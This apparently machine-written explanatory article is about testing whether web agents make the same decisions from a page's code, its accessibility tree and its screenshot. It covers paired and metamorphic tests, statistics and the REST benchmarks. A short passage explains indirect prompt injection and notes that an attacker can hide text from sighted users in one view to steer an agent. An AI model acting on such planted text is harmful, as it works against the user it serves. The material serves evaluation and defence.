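# Do AI agents make the same decision from a page's text and from its picture?

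## How one page reaches an agent as code, tree and picture

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites for a person. The person asks for something, such as a hotel booking or a desk lamp. Software gives the model the current page and carries out the clicks and keystrokes it chooses. Computer-use agents operate a whole desktop or phone in the same way.

The software can give the model a page as code, as a shorter outline of its text and controls, or as a picture of the screen. A person would expect to buy the same thing at a shop's checkout whichever of these views they saw. If an agent orders one product from the code and another from the picture, it is responding to something other than the user's wishes. An attacker who can alter one view but not the others may also be able to steer the agent without the user noticing anything on the screen.

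### The agent's loop

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that web agents share. The agent collects content from the current page and sends it to a language model with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". Software carries out the instruction, the page changes, and the agent collects content again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, calls this cycle the "agent loop". It runs until the model answers in text and requests no further action. The companion manual for web pages, *Browser use tool*, allows several actions in one turn, so the model can click a search box, type a query and press Enter after reading the page only once.

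The loop has a simple formal description in the work of Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of working copies of websites for testing agents. At step *t* the site is in some state $s_t$, which includes the contents of the cart and whatever the agent has already typed. The agent receives only an observation of that state. It picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of the task, the observation, and its own past actions and observations. If $g$ stands for the task, $h_t$ for the history and $v$ for the procedure that turns the state into a view, the decision is

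$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\, h_t,\, v(s_t))$$

where the policy $\pi$ is the rule, in practice the model and its instructions, that assigns a probability to each possible action. Zhou and colleagues write the observation as a single symbol; splitting it into $v$ and $s_t$ makes the choice of view explicit. Two runs can share the same task, history, site and model and differ only in $v$. If both views contain what the task requires, a reliable policy should act alike on each.

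Two parts of the formula also complicate the comparison. A model draws its action from a distribution, so it may choose differently when it reads the same view twice. The history usually contains earlier observations in the same view, so an early difference can affect later decisions.

### One checkout page, three views

Take an invented checkout page for a desk lamp. The server sends this code, in HTML, the language in which authors write web pages:

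```html
<body>
  <h1>Checkout</h1>
  <p>Desk lamp, quantity 1</p>
  <img src="/img/t-8841.png">
  <div class="row"><div class="btn-wrap">
    <button class="b-go" aria-label="Place order"><svg>...</svg></button>
  </div></div>
  <a href="/returns">Returns policy</a>
  <script src="/cookies.js"></script>
</body>
```

The browser turns the text into the document object model, or DOM, its full internal tree of the page's elements. Then it runs the script on the last line, which adds a cookie banner with the buttons "Accept" and "Reject". The banner is in the DOM but not in the file the server sent. When builders give an agent "the HTML", they usually mean the DOM converted back to text after the scripts have run.

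From the DOM and the page's style rules (CSS) the browser works out where everything goes and paints the pixels. A screenshot captures the result. The browser also derives an accessibility tree, a shorter tree of roles, labels and states meant for screen readers. Written out for a model, it might look like this:

```
[2] heading 'Checkout'
[3] paragraph ''
      StaticText 'Desk lamp, quantity 1'
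[4] image ''
[7] button 'Place order'
[9] link 'Returns policy'
[11] dialog 'Cookies'
      StaticText 'We use cookies.'
      [13] button 'Accept'
      [14] button 'Reject'
```

The numbering has gaps where the wrappers, the icon's drawing code and the script were removed. Suppose the button shows only a tick, the image shows "Total €49.00", the link is below the bottom edge of the window, and the banner covers part of the button.

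| Part of the page | HTML from the DOM | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order button | label, classes, wrappers, icon code | role and label | a tick, partly covered |
| Price | a file name | an image without a name | "Total €49.00" |
| Returns link | present, with its address | present, unless the builder filters by visibility | absent until the agent scrolls |
| Cookie banner | last in the code | last in the tree | in front of everything |

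Only the picture contains the price. An agent told to buy the lamp if it costs less than €50 cannot do the task from the code or the tree, so a fair comparison of the views has to exclude such tasks or treat them separately. Builders can supply some of the missing information. *Region4Web* (2026) adds the file address to any image that has no name, but here the address is "t-8841.png", which doesn't include the price.

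An element can appear in the picture but not the tree, or in the tree but not the picture. Elements are in the tree by default, according to *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* from W3C, the body that sets web standards. The style `display:none` removes an element from both the tree and the screen. The attribute `aria-hidden` removes it only from the tree, as the table in University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* shows, so a sighted user still sees it. Elements that a page doesn't draw but also doesn't explicitly hide stay in the tree, according to Boxhall, Gash and Kearney's *Hiding and updating content*. Designers use such elements to help blind users, and an attacker can use them to plant text that a sighted user never sees.

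The tree also follows the order of the code, so the banner comes last even though a person has to deal with it first. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) identifies this mismatch between hierarchy and visual layout as a weakness of methods that only shorten the tree. Vardanyan (2025) notes in *Building Browser Agents*, an account of running a commercial browser agent, that the agent may click something in the background while a dialog is open if the tree does not record which elements lie on top of others.

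The tree can also lose the grouping of elements. BrowserGym, a widely used framework for web agents, deletes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, and *Region4Web* points out that this collapses related items into one flat list. This is harmless when the cart holds a single lamp, but if it holds two products, each with its own "Remove" button, an agent reading the flattened tree may have to guess from the order which button belongs to which product, while the code shows this directly. *Region4Web* therefore keeps a wrapper when at least two of its branches contain something visible.

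A real page follows much the same pattern as the invented one. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, a tree and a screenshot. The HTML opens with a header that declares the character encoding and the title. The tree starts at the visible heading and lists each link with its role and a note that it is clickable.

### Why builders choose one view over another

Code has the most detail. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide by Kulikowski and More, lists nesting, identifiers and the page's raw text among the things an agent can get from it. If a "Buy Now" button sits inside a product's container, the agent can assume that the button belongs to that product. In the experiments of *Read More, Think More* (2026), the HTML also included layout information, taken from the style rules, that was missing from the tree.

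Code is long. Vardanyan shows one form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines of tree. Builders therefore shorten the code before the agent reads it. According to *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), some score each element against the task and keep the best matches, some delete scripts and metadata by rule, and others use a language model to choose what to keep. Builders trim trees too. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) deletes a text node when the element above it already contains the same words, which loses nothing. Vardanyan has a small model trim long lists, so the main model might see only the first five of 50 products, with the option of requesting the rest. Two agents that both "read the tree" may therefore have read different things, and a shopping agent that reads a trimmed list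 may never consider the sixth product.

Some tools drop the structure and send plain text or Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and lists. This suits articles, but on a checkout page it leaves out much of what an agent needs to act.

It is less clear which view is cheapest. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word or its equivalent in image data. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. The trees in one of Vardanyan's cost comparisons used 8,000 to 12,000. Yet Kulikowski and More call screenshots slow and expensive, and Anthropic advises developers that reading the tree of a typical page often costs less than a screenshot. These accounts probably differ because builders send different amounts of the tree. Anthropic's tool returns only visible elements by default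 and can return only the interactive ones, whereas Vardanyan's agent starts from the whole page.

Screenshots are more widely available than trees. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers desktops, phones and the web, uses screenshots as its main setting because every platform supplies them, while trees vary by application and may be incomplete or missing. A tree's quality also depends on how well the site is built. Google's *Accessibility for agents* warns that a missing label can stop an agent from completing a task, just as it can stop a blind user. Programs such as Figma draw their workspace on a single canvas, so the tree contains nothing about the objects inside it. Screenshots also have gaps. The operating system draws some dropdown menus, so a capture of the browser's page area misses them. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) adds that a picture may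 show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to a working button or what pressing it would do.

The view also affects how the agent clicks. With a tree, the model names an element, as in `click [7]`, and the software finds it. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates, which have to fall on the target. Small controls are harder to hit when software shrinks the image. Anthropic calculates that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen ends up about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. Element numbers still work when the layout shifts, but a number can later refer to a different element. Vardanyan describes a "Cancel" button that is replaced by a "Delete" button with the same number, and guards against this by attaching a version to each reference. Anyone who compares decisions across views has to work out which element each pair of coordinates hits. In the checkout example, `click [7]`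 and a click on the tick are the same choice, but a click on the button's lower edge hits the cookie banner.

Set-of-marks is a compromise that mixes picture and code. Software finds the clickable elements in the DOM, draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot, and lets the model answer "click 5". Vardanyan finds that this works well with a handful of elements but badly on a calendar, where the labels cover one another. Because the boxes come from the DOM, anything drawn on a canvas gets no number.

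Many builders now combine views. Vardanyan's agent gets a fresh tree after every action and requests a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. Liu and colleagues' agent tries the tree first, then optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in an image, and finally the model's own vision. Mixed input closes some gaps, but it makes an agent harder to study because an observer cannot easily tell which view led to a given click. Shapira and colleagues note that it also gives an attacker more than one way in.

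### What agents read in 2026

Products that operate a whole computer mostly work from pictures. Anthropic's desktop tool uses screenshots and coordinates. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the same method for Google's model, and Microsoft documents a repeating cycle of screenshot, action and new screenshot. OpenAI still supports such a tool but recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the interface. These programs can return text as well as images, so what the model reads depends partly on the code it has just written.

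Browser products rely more on structure. Anthropic's browser tool provides the tree, the page's visible text and screenshots, and the company advises developers to read the tree before taking a screenshot and to use coordinates where the tree doesn't help. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which connects models to browsers, provides snapshots of the tree. OpenAI states in *Publishers and Developers*, its answers for website owners, that the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser interprets pages through ARIA tags, the labels and roles that page authors add for screen readers. Vardanyan, who tested Atlas in October 2025, saw it struggle with calendars in a way that suggested it was working from screenshots. Both accounts could be right if the agent uses ARIA tags and screenshots.

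### Terms for attacks and detectors

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in content that an agent will read, to redirect it from the user's task. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the user's computer, because the instruction can be in a product review, a forum post or an advertisement. Anthropic warns that it may be in an image as well as in a page's text. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

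A detector is software that flags suspicious pages or steps. Its recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages or steps that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged pages or steps that are real attacks. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages. On 500 attacks and 500 harmless pages, its F1 is about 0.92. On 1,000 pages with ten attacks, it catches nine attacks but wrongly flags about 50 harmless pages, and its F1 falls to about 0.26.

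## Running a paired test of one agent on several views

A paired test gives one agent the same task on the same page several times and changes only the view. If the agent's decisions vary more between views than between repeats of a single view, the view is affecting them. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the views, for example the accessibility tree and a screenshot.
2. Check that each view contains everything the task requires.
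3. Freeze the page, so that every run starts from the same state.
4. Keep the model, its instructions, its history and its available actions the same.
5. Run the agent several times on each view.
6. Work out which actions amount to the same decision.
7. Compare the disagreement between views with the disagreement between repeats of one view.

### Metamorphic testing

The right action on a page is often hard to identify, because a shopper may reach the same product through the search box, a menu or a banner. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the prediction held. For example, if adding a stop makes a route planner's shortest route from Lyon to Turin shorter, the tester can tell that the planner is faulty without knowing the true shortest distance.

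For a web agent, the tester changes the view and predicts that the decision will stay the same. If the decision changes, the tester has found a fault without anyone labeling the correct action, but can't tell from the change which view led to the mistake. The render-equivalence rate, a measure for typed and pictured text, uses the same idea. Metamorphic testing, as the method is called, dates from 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its uses with language models, which range from code repair to browser extensions.

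De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, ran a paired test on seven language models. They took 19 science problems and rewrote each one, for instance by paraphrasing it, reordering its facts or presenting it as a business case. They also resubmitted each problem unchanged to see how much the answers varied by chance. They counted an answer as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was stable in 79.6% of cases and Hermes-4-70B in 50.7%. These rates include chance variation, so some of the instability may not come from the rewriting.

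Hermes-4-70B was less stable, but its answers were closer to the reference solutions, with an average similarity of 0.667 against 0.514 for the Qwen model. An agent can be consistently wrong, so the results of a test of views should include how often the agent succeeds as well as how often its decisions match across views.

### Checking that the views are equivalent

Whether two views are equivalent depends on the task. On the checkout page with the desk lamp, the tree and the screenshot are equivalent for placing the order, but not for the task with the €50 limit. The tester therefore has to list the facts and controls the task requires and find each one in every view.

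The check should use the exact input that the model receives, because software may have shortened it. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that grade other agents' work, warns its judging agent that a tree with a truncation notice may lack its final part. Even the full tree may lack labels, since Vardanyan notes that many commercial sites don't fully follow the accessibility guidelines. A good practical check is to have a person attempt the task from each view alone. BrowseSafe++, a benchmark for injection detectors, includes a comparable check that content survives in every view.

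The check sorts tasks into three groups, which call for different behaviour:

| Relation between the views | Checkout example | What a reliable agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Code and picture both give €49 | Makes the same decision from each |
| One lacks needed information | Only the picture gives the price | Buys from the picture; with the tree, looks further or reports that the price is missing |
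| Contradictory | The code gives €49, the picture €94 | Has no safe basis for buying from either view alone |

Only the equivalent views give a reliable measure of consistency. When the views contradict each other, an agent that reads one at a time cannot detect the conflict, and may reach opposite decisions even if it acts sensibly on each. Such cases matter for detecting tampering, but including them would distort a score for ordinary consistency.

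*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of agent safety in business software, includes 80 tasks in which one view lacks what the agent needs. The tasks use SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. In 40 of them, the picture has the advantage. In one, the rows of a contact list are coloured green or pink, and the agent must count the rows of a given colour. The tree lists the 12 contacts without their colours. In another, the agent must find the third-quarter figure in a chart of quarterly revenue drawn on a canvas, and the tree doesn't include that figure.

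A third task rotates the contact table by 90 degrees, so that its rows appear as columns, and asks which contact is in a certain position, such as the leftmost column. The missing information is harder to notice here because the tree still lists the contacts in the order they appear in the code, so an agent may confidently name the wrong person.

In the other 40 tasks, structured text has the advantage. In one, the agent has to give the name in row 45 of an added 50-row table. The tree includes the whole table, while the screenshot stops at about row 33. In another, each contact has a priority level in a hidden attribute, but the screenshot shows only names and email addresses.

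If an agent counts the green rows from the screenshot but reports from the tree that it can't tell, it has not been inconsistent, because both answers are right for what it could see. Counting these tasks as ordinary disagreements would make an honest agent look worse than one that guessed correctly. The tasks are better for testing whether an agent notices that information is missing. A tester who wants to measure consistency could fix them, for instance by writing the colour in words beside each name.

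Levy and colleagues describe each task as solvable from only one modality, but that depends on what the agent may do and which form of the code it gets. An agent with screenshots can scroll to row 45, and an agent that receives the HTML with the style rules might work out the row colours, even though the tree omits them. Levy and colleagues also say the hidden attributes appear in the tree, but browsers don't normally copy custom data attributes into it, so anyone reusing the task should print the tree first to check.

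A combined view is also worth adding. Shen and colleagues' benchmark has screenshot-only, tree-only and combined modes. If an agent makes one choice from the tree and another from the screenshot, and repeats its tree-only choice when it has both, the tree probably influences it more than the screenshot does.

### Freezing the page and everything else

For a single decision, freezing the page is simple. The tester captures all the views from the same moment, gives each to the model, and records the chosen action without carrying it out. If the captures came from different moments, a cookie banner could appear in the screenshot but not in the tree. Live pages can also change between observation and click, which is another reason to work from saved copies.

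Decisions in the middle of a task are harder to reproduce, because they can depend on the cart, the login and the running scripts. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, solved this problem for training agents by saving checkpoints. Each checkpoint stores the task, the history the agent can see, the current observation and a link to a saved copy of the running environment. That copy includes the browser's memory, which a screenshot or saved cookies would not preserve. Restoring a checkpoint took about three seconds in both of their environments, while repeating ten earlier actions took 11 to 16 seconds. Repeating the actions can also lead to a different page if something loads late or an animation is still running.

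Restored copies may not be identical. Chai and colleagues close open network connections when they restore a copy, and they warn that their checks don't prove copies are completely equivalent when outside services are involved. A tester can reduce the risk by capturing the views again after each restore and comparing them with the saved ones.

The agent's model version, sampling settings, window size and task wording should also stay fixed. The history is easy to overlook. If it contains earlier screenshots, an agent meant to read only the tree has also seen the picture. A history written in neutral text, such as "opened the cart, set quantity to 1", avoids this.

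Views often come with their own action formats, which can mislead a tester. An agent that clicks by coordinates may miss a button because of poor aim, not because it made a different decision. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop, uses one set of actions for every view and defines all coordinates on a 1920 by 1080 screen. A tree can also support coordinates if it lists each element's position, as the tree in *AJ-Bench* does. Running the agent on the tree once with element numbers and once with coordinates shows how much difference the action format alone makes.

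Some actions may be available in only one view. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) handles a similar mismatch between models and benchmarks by scoring only steps whose predicted action exists in both sets of actions. It reports results only for tasks where at least 95% of steps qualify. A test of views can use the same rule, but it should also report how many steps it dropped, because an agent may depend on the excluded actions in one view.

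### Deciding whether two actions match

After the runs, the tester has actions in different formats. Element numbers are easy to compare because the views can share them. In *TimeWarp*'s example page, the link "HomePage" has the number 7 in both the HTML and the tree. Set-of-marks can use the same numbers too. The agent's instructions in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) state that the numbers drawn on the screenshot correspond to those in the tree, and that some elements in the tree may not appear in the picture.

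Coordinates take more work, but *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), an account of a browsing agent, describes a usable method. The software gets a list of the elements under the point from the browser, checks them from front to back, and takes the first one that is interactive or is inside an interactive element. On the checkout page, this correctly distinguishes a click on the tick from one on the button's covered edge. If the point falls on an embedded page from the same site, the software repeats the search inside that page.

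When the centre of the target area is empty or has the wrong label, *RunAgent SuperBrowser* tries a grid of 25 points in the area and picks the best candidate. This helps in normal use, but a test should record the original miss. Otherwise the agent gets credit for a decision that its original click would not have carried out.

Testers often take a shortcut and treat two clicks as equal if they are close together. Chai and colleagues allow a difference of 5% of the screen's width and height, which on a 1280 by 720 screen is 64 pixels across and 36 down. "Accept" and "Reject" buttons are often closer together than that. *Bel* (2026), which presents a way to improve visual agents without training, uses a tolerance of 14% of the screen. Its scoring rule also ignores the name of the action, so hovering over the right point, or declaring the task finished there, counts as a correct click. Requiring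 the name to match as well increased the method's measured benefit for all three models tested. The matching rule can change the result, so a tester should choose it before looking at the data.

The test needs a separate rule for comparing typed text. Chai and colleagues treat all text entry as the same action, whatever is typed. That was adequate for their purpose of finding moments when a model is unsure what kind of action to take, but in a purchase test it would count ordering one lamp and ordering ten as the same action.

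Even requiring two choices to match on the exact element can be too strict, because web pages often offer the same action in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens with a program that clicks many points on a page and records what each click does, such as opening an address, submitting a form or changing the visible page. The program blocks any request that would leave the page or alter the server's data, so every click starts from the same state. Two clicks count as equivalent if they have the same outcome.

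Yuan and colleagues examined Gitea, a site for storing code, and a demonstration shop called Oscar. On Gitea, 17.7% of working targets did not fit the usual assumption that one box on the screen corresponds to one action, compared with 31.2% in the shop. Most of these had a duplicate elsewhere on the page. For example, a product's image and its title both open the product page. They then checked clicks that the usual scoring had marked wrong for missing the box. About one in five of these clicks on Gitea and one in three in the shop did exactly what the instruction asked.

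An agent might favour the title link when it reads the tree and the large image when it sees the screenshot. Matching by element would then produce a disagreement on almost every product, although the agent opens the same page each time. Repeating the runs would not average out this error, because it always adds disagreements.

Matching by outcome can also count different actions as the same. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 of the targets that their program had flagged and found two errors. In one, the "Delete" links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the program treated them as one action. Deleting the wrong label or removing the wrong item from a cart is a serious mistake. When a dialog comes before the actual effect, the tester needs to follow the action one step further or compare the target as well as the outcome.

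### Comparing steps or end states

Comparing single steps works well for a frozen page and a specific question, such as which button the agent presses at checkout. It works less well across a whole task, because different views require different steps. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button that an agent reading the tree can select at once. Comparing the two runs step by step would show a disagreement even if both agents bought the same lamp.

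The steps of two runs also stop being comparable once the agents click different things, because they then see different pages. To get data on every step, a tester can move both agents along one reference path, giving them the correct history and page at each step regardless of their earlier choices. This shows how they decide in states they might never have reached on their own.

For complete tasks, comparing end states usually makes more sense. Gupta (2025) did this in *ReliabilityBench*, which adapts metamorphic testing to agents. He reworded tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and required only that the agent reach an equivalent result. For a flight booking, his program checks that the reservation is confirmed for the right passenger and ignores the steps the agent took. The success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 88.1%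 when he paraphrased them and added distractions and corrections.

A pass-or-fail check can still miss differences between views. If an agent orders a floor lamp when given the tree and a ceiling lamp when given the screenshot, and both runs fail, the check records no difference. A purchase test should therefore compare the product, quantity, price, delivery address and any extras, but ignore details that change every time, such as the order number. It should also log harmful steps, since two runs can end with the same order even if one gave the user's phone number to an advertiser.

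### Subtracting the agent's own noise

Language models can produce different results from the same input and settings. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 programming tasks. Across ten repeats of the same set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model chooses.

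Small differences between runs quickly led to larger ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more between runs than the average score does. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80 in three runs, but the Qwen model's scores varied widely. If a tester runs each view only once, a difference between the views may just be variation between runs.

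The remedy is to measure how often repeats of one view disagree and subtract that. Suppose the agent chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i$ when it reads the tree and $q_i$ when it reads the screenshot. One run on each view gives the same action $i$ with probability $p_i q_i$. Adding up over all actions gives the chance of agreement, so the cross-view disagreement is

$$D_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$$

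Two runs on the tree agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and two runs on the screenshot agree with probability $\sum_i q_i^2$. The average disagreement within a view is therefore

$$D_{\text{within}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i^2 + q_i^2\right)$$

The difference between them is the excess disagreement:

$$D_{\text{cross}} - D_{\text{within}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i^2 + q_i^2 - 2p_i q_i\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

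This sum of squares can't be negative. It is zero only if the agent chooses each action with the same probability under both views, and it reaches one if the agent always takes one action from the tree and always takes another from the screenshot.

Suppose that on the checkout page the agent presses "Place order" in 80% of runs with the tree and closes the cookie banner in the other 20%. With the screenshot, where the banner covers part of the button, it presses "Place order" in 40% of runs and closes the banner in 60%. So $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.6)$.

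- Across views, the runs agree with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$, so they disagree with probability 0.56.
- Two runs on the tree disagree with probability $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$, and two on the screenshot with probability $1 - 0.52 = 0.48$. The average is 0.40.
- The excess is $0.56 - 0.40 = 0.16$.

Running each view once would produce different actions more than half the time, but most of that disagreement would remain even if the view never changed, so a tester could wrongly blame the view for all of it. Because the excess squares the differences, it is very small for small shifts. If the share of runs that press "Place order" moves by 10 percentage points, the excess is only 0.01. It therefore makes sense to report the shift as well, which is 40 points in the example.

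In practice the tester has counts instead of probabilities. Putting the observed shares straight into the formula exaggerates the excess, because in effect it compares each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. Chai and colleagues use an estimate that avoids this by counting only pairs of different runs. If $n_j$ of $N$ runs on a view chose action $j$, the disagreement within that view is

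$$\hat{D} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j (n_j - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose eight runs on the tree produce six orders and two clicks on the banner, and eight runs on the screenshot produce three orders and five clicks on the banner. The disagreement within each view is 0.429 for the tree and 0.536 for the screenshot, an average of 0.482. The cross-view disagreement is $1 - (6 \times 3 + 2 \times 5)/64 = 0.563$, so the excess is 0.08. Using the raw shares would have given an excess of 0.14.

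The corrected estimate for a single page can be negative. For example, it is −0.07 if both views split 4 to 4. The tester should leave negative values as they are, because raising them to zero would make the average over many pages too high again.

### Significance and sample size

One page rarely gives enough evidence to tell whether the view affects the agent's decision, so the test has to combine results from many pages. For the counts of 6 to 2 and 3 to 5, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.31. This means a gap at least that large would appear in almost a third of tests even if the view had no effect.

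A shuffling test suits this design. For each page, the tester pools the runs from both views and divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes. The tester then computes the average excess over all pages and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average excess is at least as large as the observed one. Runs never move from one page to another, so a page that is difficult under both views can't create a false difference.

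For results that are simply right or wrong, many researchers use McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks where the two views had different results. Suppose that among 200 tasks, the agent succeeds on 30 only with the tree and on 14 only with the screenshot. The test statistic is $(30-14)^2/(30+14) = 5.8$, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. But the test measures whether one view leads to more success, not whether the agent makes the same decisions from both. If the split were 22 and 22, the success rates would be equal and the statistic would be zero, even though the results would differ on 44 tasks.

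A test based on single runs can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues trained models with two kinds of reward and compared them using McNemar's test. The first kind did better with one random training seed (p = 0.03), but the second did better with another (p = 0.02). Agents that vary between runs can produce similar reversals.

The number of runs and pages needed depends on two sources of uncertainty, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and more repeats reduce it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. In most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the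 tester runs each model once and ignores the pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4. Comparing one model on two views of a page should benefit at least as much, since the same tasks are likely to be hard in both views.

Published recommendations for the number of runs define a run differently. Bjarnason and colleagues count one run as an attempt at all 500 tasks. They recommend about nine runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts, to detect a difference of 2 points with 80% probability, and 36 runs to detect a difference of 1 point. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, recommends about 100 attempts on a single scenario to detect a drop of 10 points with 90% probability.

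For excess disagreement, a rough formula gives the number of pages $T$:

$$T \approx \left(\frac{2.8\, s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest average excess worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the estimates from page to page. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. If an agent splits evenly between two actions under both views, eight runs per view give an $s$ of about 0.09. Detecting an average excess of 0.03 then takes about 70 pages, or about 1,100 runs. Real pages differ from one another, which raises $s$, so a small pilot is useful for estimating it. Doubling the runs per page halves $s$ while the agent's own noise dominates, but once differences between pages dominate, only adding pages helps.

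Those pages also have to be independent. Twenty product pages from one shop share a template, so if the template confuses the agent in the screenshot, it will do so on all twenty. Several steps from one task aren't independent either. When estimating uncertainty, the tester should resample whole sites or tasks rather than individual pages.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compares an agent that read only the tree with one that also received a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree and in 11 of 105 with both, which was not a significant difference. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to +10 percentage points, so the screenshot could have doubled the attack success rate without the test detecting it. The result was a reasonable basis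 for using the tree alone by default, since that takes less compute, but it doesn't show that the views are interchangeable.

Bhardwaj handles this problem by letting a test end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. To apply this to views, the tester would first choose a tolerable excess, such as 0.05. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval lies below that value and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the test needs more runs. Adding runs until an ordinary test reaches significance would produce too many false alarms, so Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. In his experiments, the sequential test cut the number of trials by 78%.

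## Whether models reason alike from typed and pictured text

The simplest paired test uses no website, so the model has nothing to click. A tester who knows the correct answer gives the model a typed question, then a picture of the same words, and compares the answers. If they differ, an agent built on that model may well act differently on a page's text and on its picture, even when neither is missing any information.

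### The REST benchmarks

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built two benchmarks of this kind, REST and REST+ (short for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), and ran 15 models on them. In REST, each model answers every question as text, as an image and as a mixture. For a multiple-choice question, the mixture has the question as a picture and the options as text. For an open problem, the background is a picture and the final question is typed. The instructions tell the model to reason step by step in all three forms.

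Van Sprang and colleagues first used a separate prompt to have the model transcribe the picture without solving anything. The main results include only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. They also made the pictures easy to read, with black type on white at 200 dots per inch (DPI), and left out questions longer than 800 characters or containing mathematical typesetting.

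The questions come from four sets. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM-Symbolic has arithmetic word problems. SoEBench has 150 new puzzles in which the model must use a few equations, such as 2A + B = 15, to find the value of another expression. Because the puzzles are new, no model can have seen them in training, and they use so few symbols that almost every model transcribed them perfectly.

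Two measures summarise the results. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms, whether or not the answer is correct. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) covers only questions that the model can solve in at least one form, and counts how often it fails in another:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all three forms}}{\text{all questions}}$$

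$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{questions with one or two correct answers out of three}}{\text{questions with at least one correct answer}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in three forms. It gets 80 right in all three forms, ten right in only one or two, and ten wrong in all three. On six of the last ten, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Its RER is 86%, because the six repeated mistakes count as consistent. Its CFR is 10/90, or about 11%.

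### How consistent the models were

The table shows eight of the 15 models, with results only for questions they had transcribed correctly. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four question sets.

| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU accuracy, typed | MMLU accuracy, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
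| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
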